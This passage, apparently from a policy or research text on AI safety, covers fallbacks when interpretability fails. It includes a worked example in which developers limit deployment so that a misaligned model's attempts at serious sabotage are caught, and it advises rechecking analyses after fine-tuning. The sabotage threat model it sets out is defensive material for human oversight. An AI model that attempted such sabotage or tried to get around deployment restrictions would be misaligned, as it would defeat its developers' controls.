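| Confirming that a model has forgotten hazardous knowledge | Assume that it has not, and restrict access |
| Explaining an incident | Controlled changes to the prompt, and limits on the model until someone finds the cause |

A fallback should not share a cause of failure with the method it replaces.

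Finally, developers should set limits on deployment without relying on evidence from interpretability. Suppose a developer wants the chance of serious sabotage to be no more than 1 per cent, and assumes that any misaligned model will attempt it. If the chance of misalignment is 10 per cent, restrictions on what the model can do must stop 90 per cent of attempts. If the developer trusts a clean inspection and lowers its estimate of misalignment to 2.2 per cent, restrictions that stop 54 per cent of attempts seem sufficient. But if the inspection was worthless, the real chance of sabotage is 10 × 0.46 = 4.6 per cent, more than four times the target.

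Developers could relax some restrictions once a method has proved effective at finding problems it was not designed to find. They should check the method again whenever the model changes. Barez and colleagues recommend that regulators recheck automated analyses after a developer fine-tunes a model, because an earlier result that showed no problems may no longer apply.
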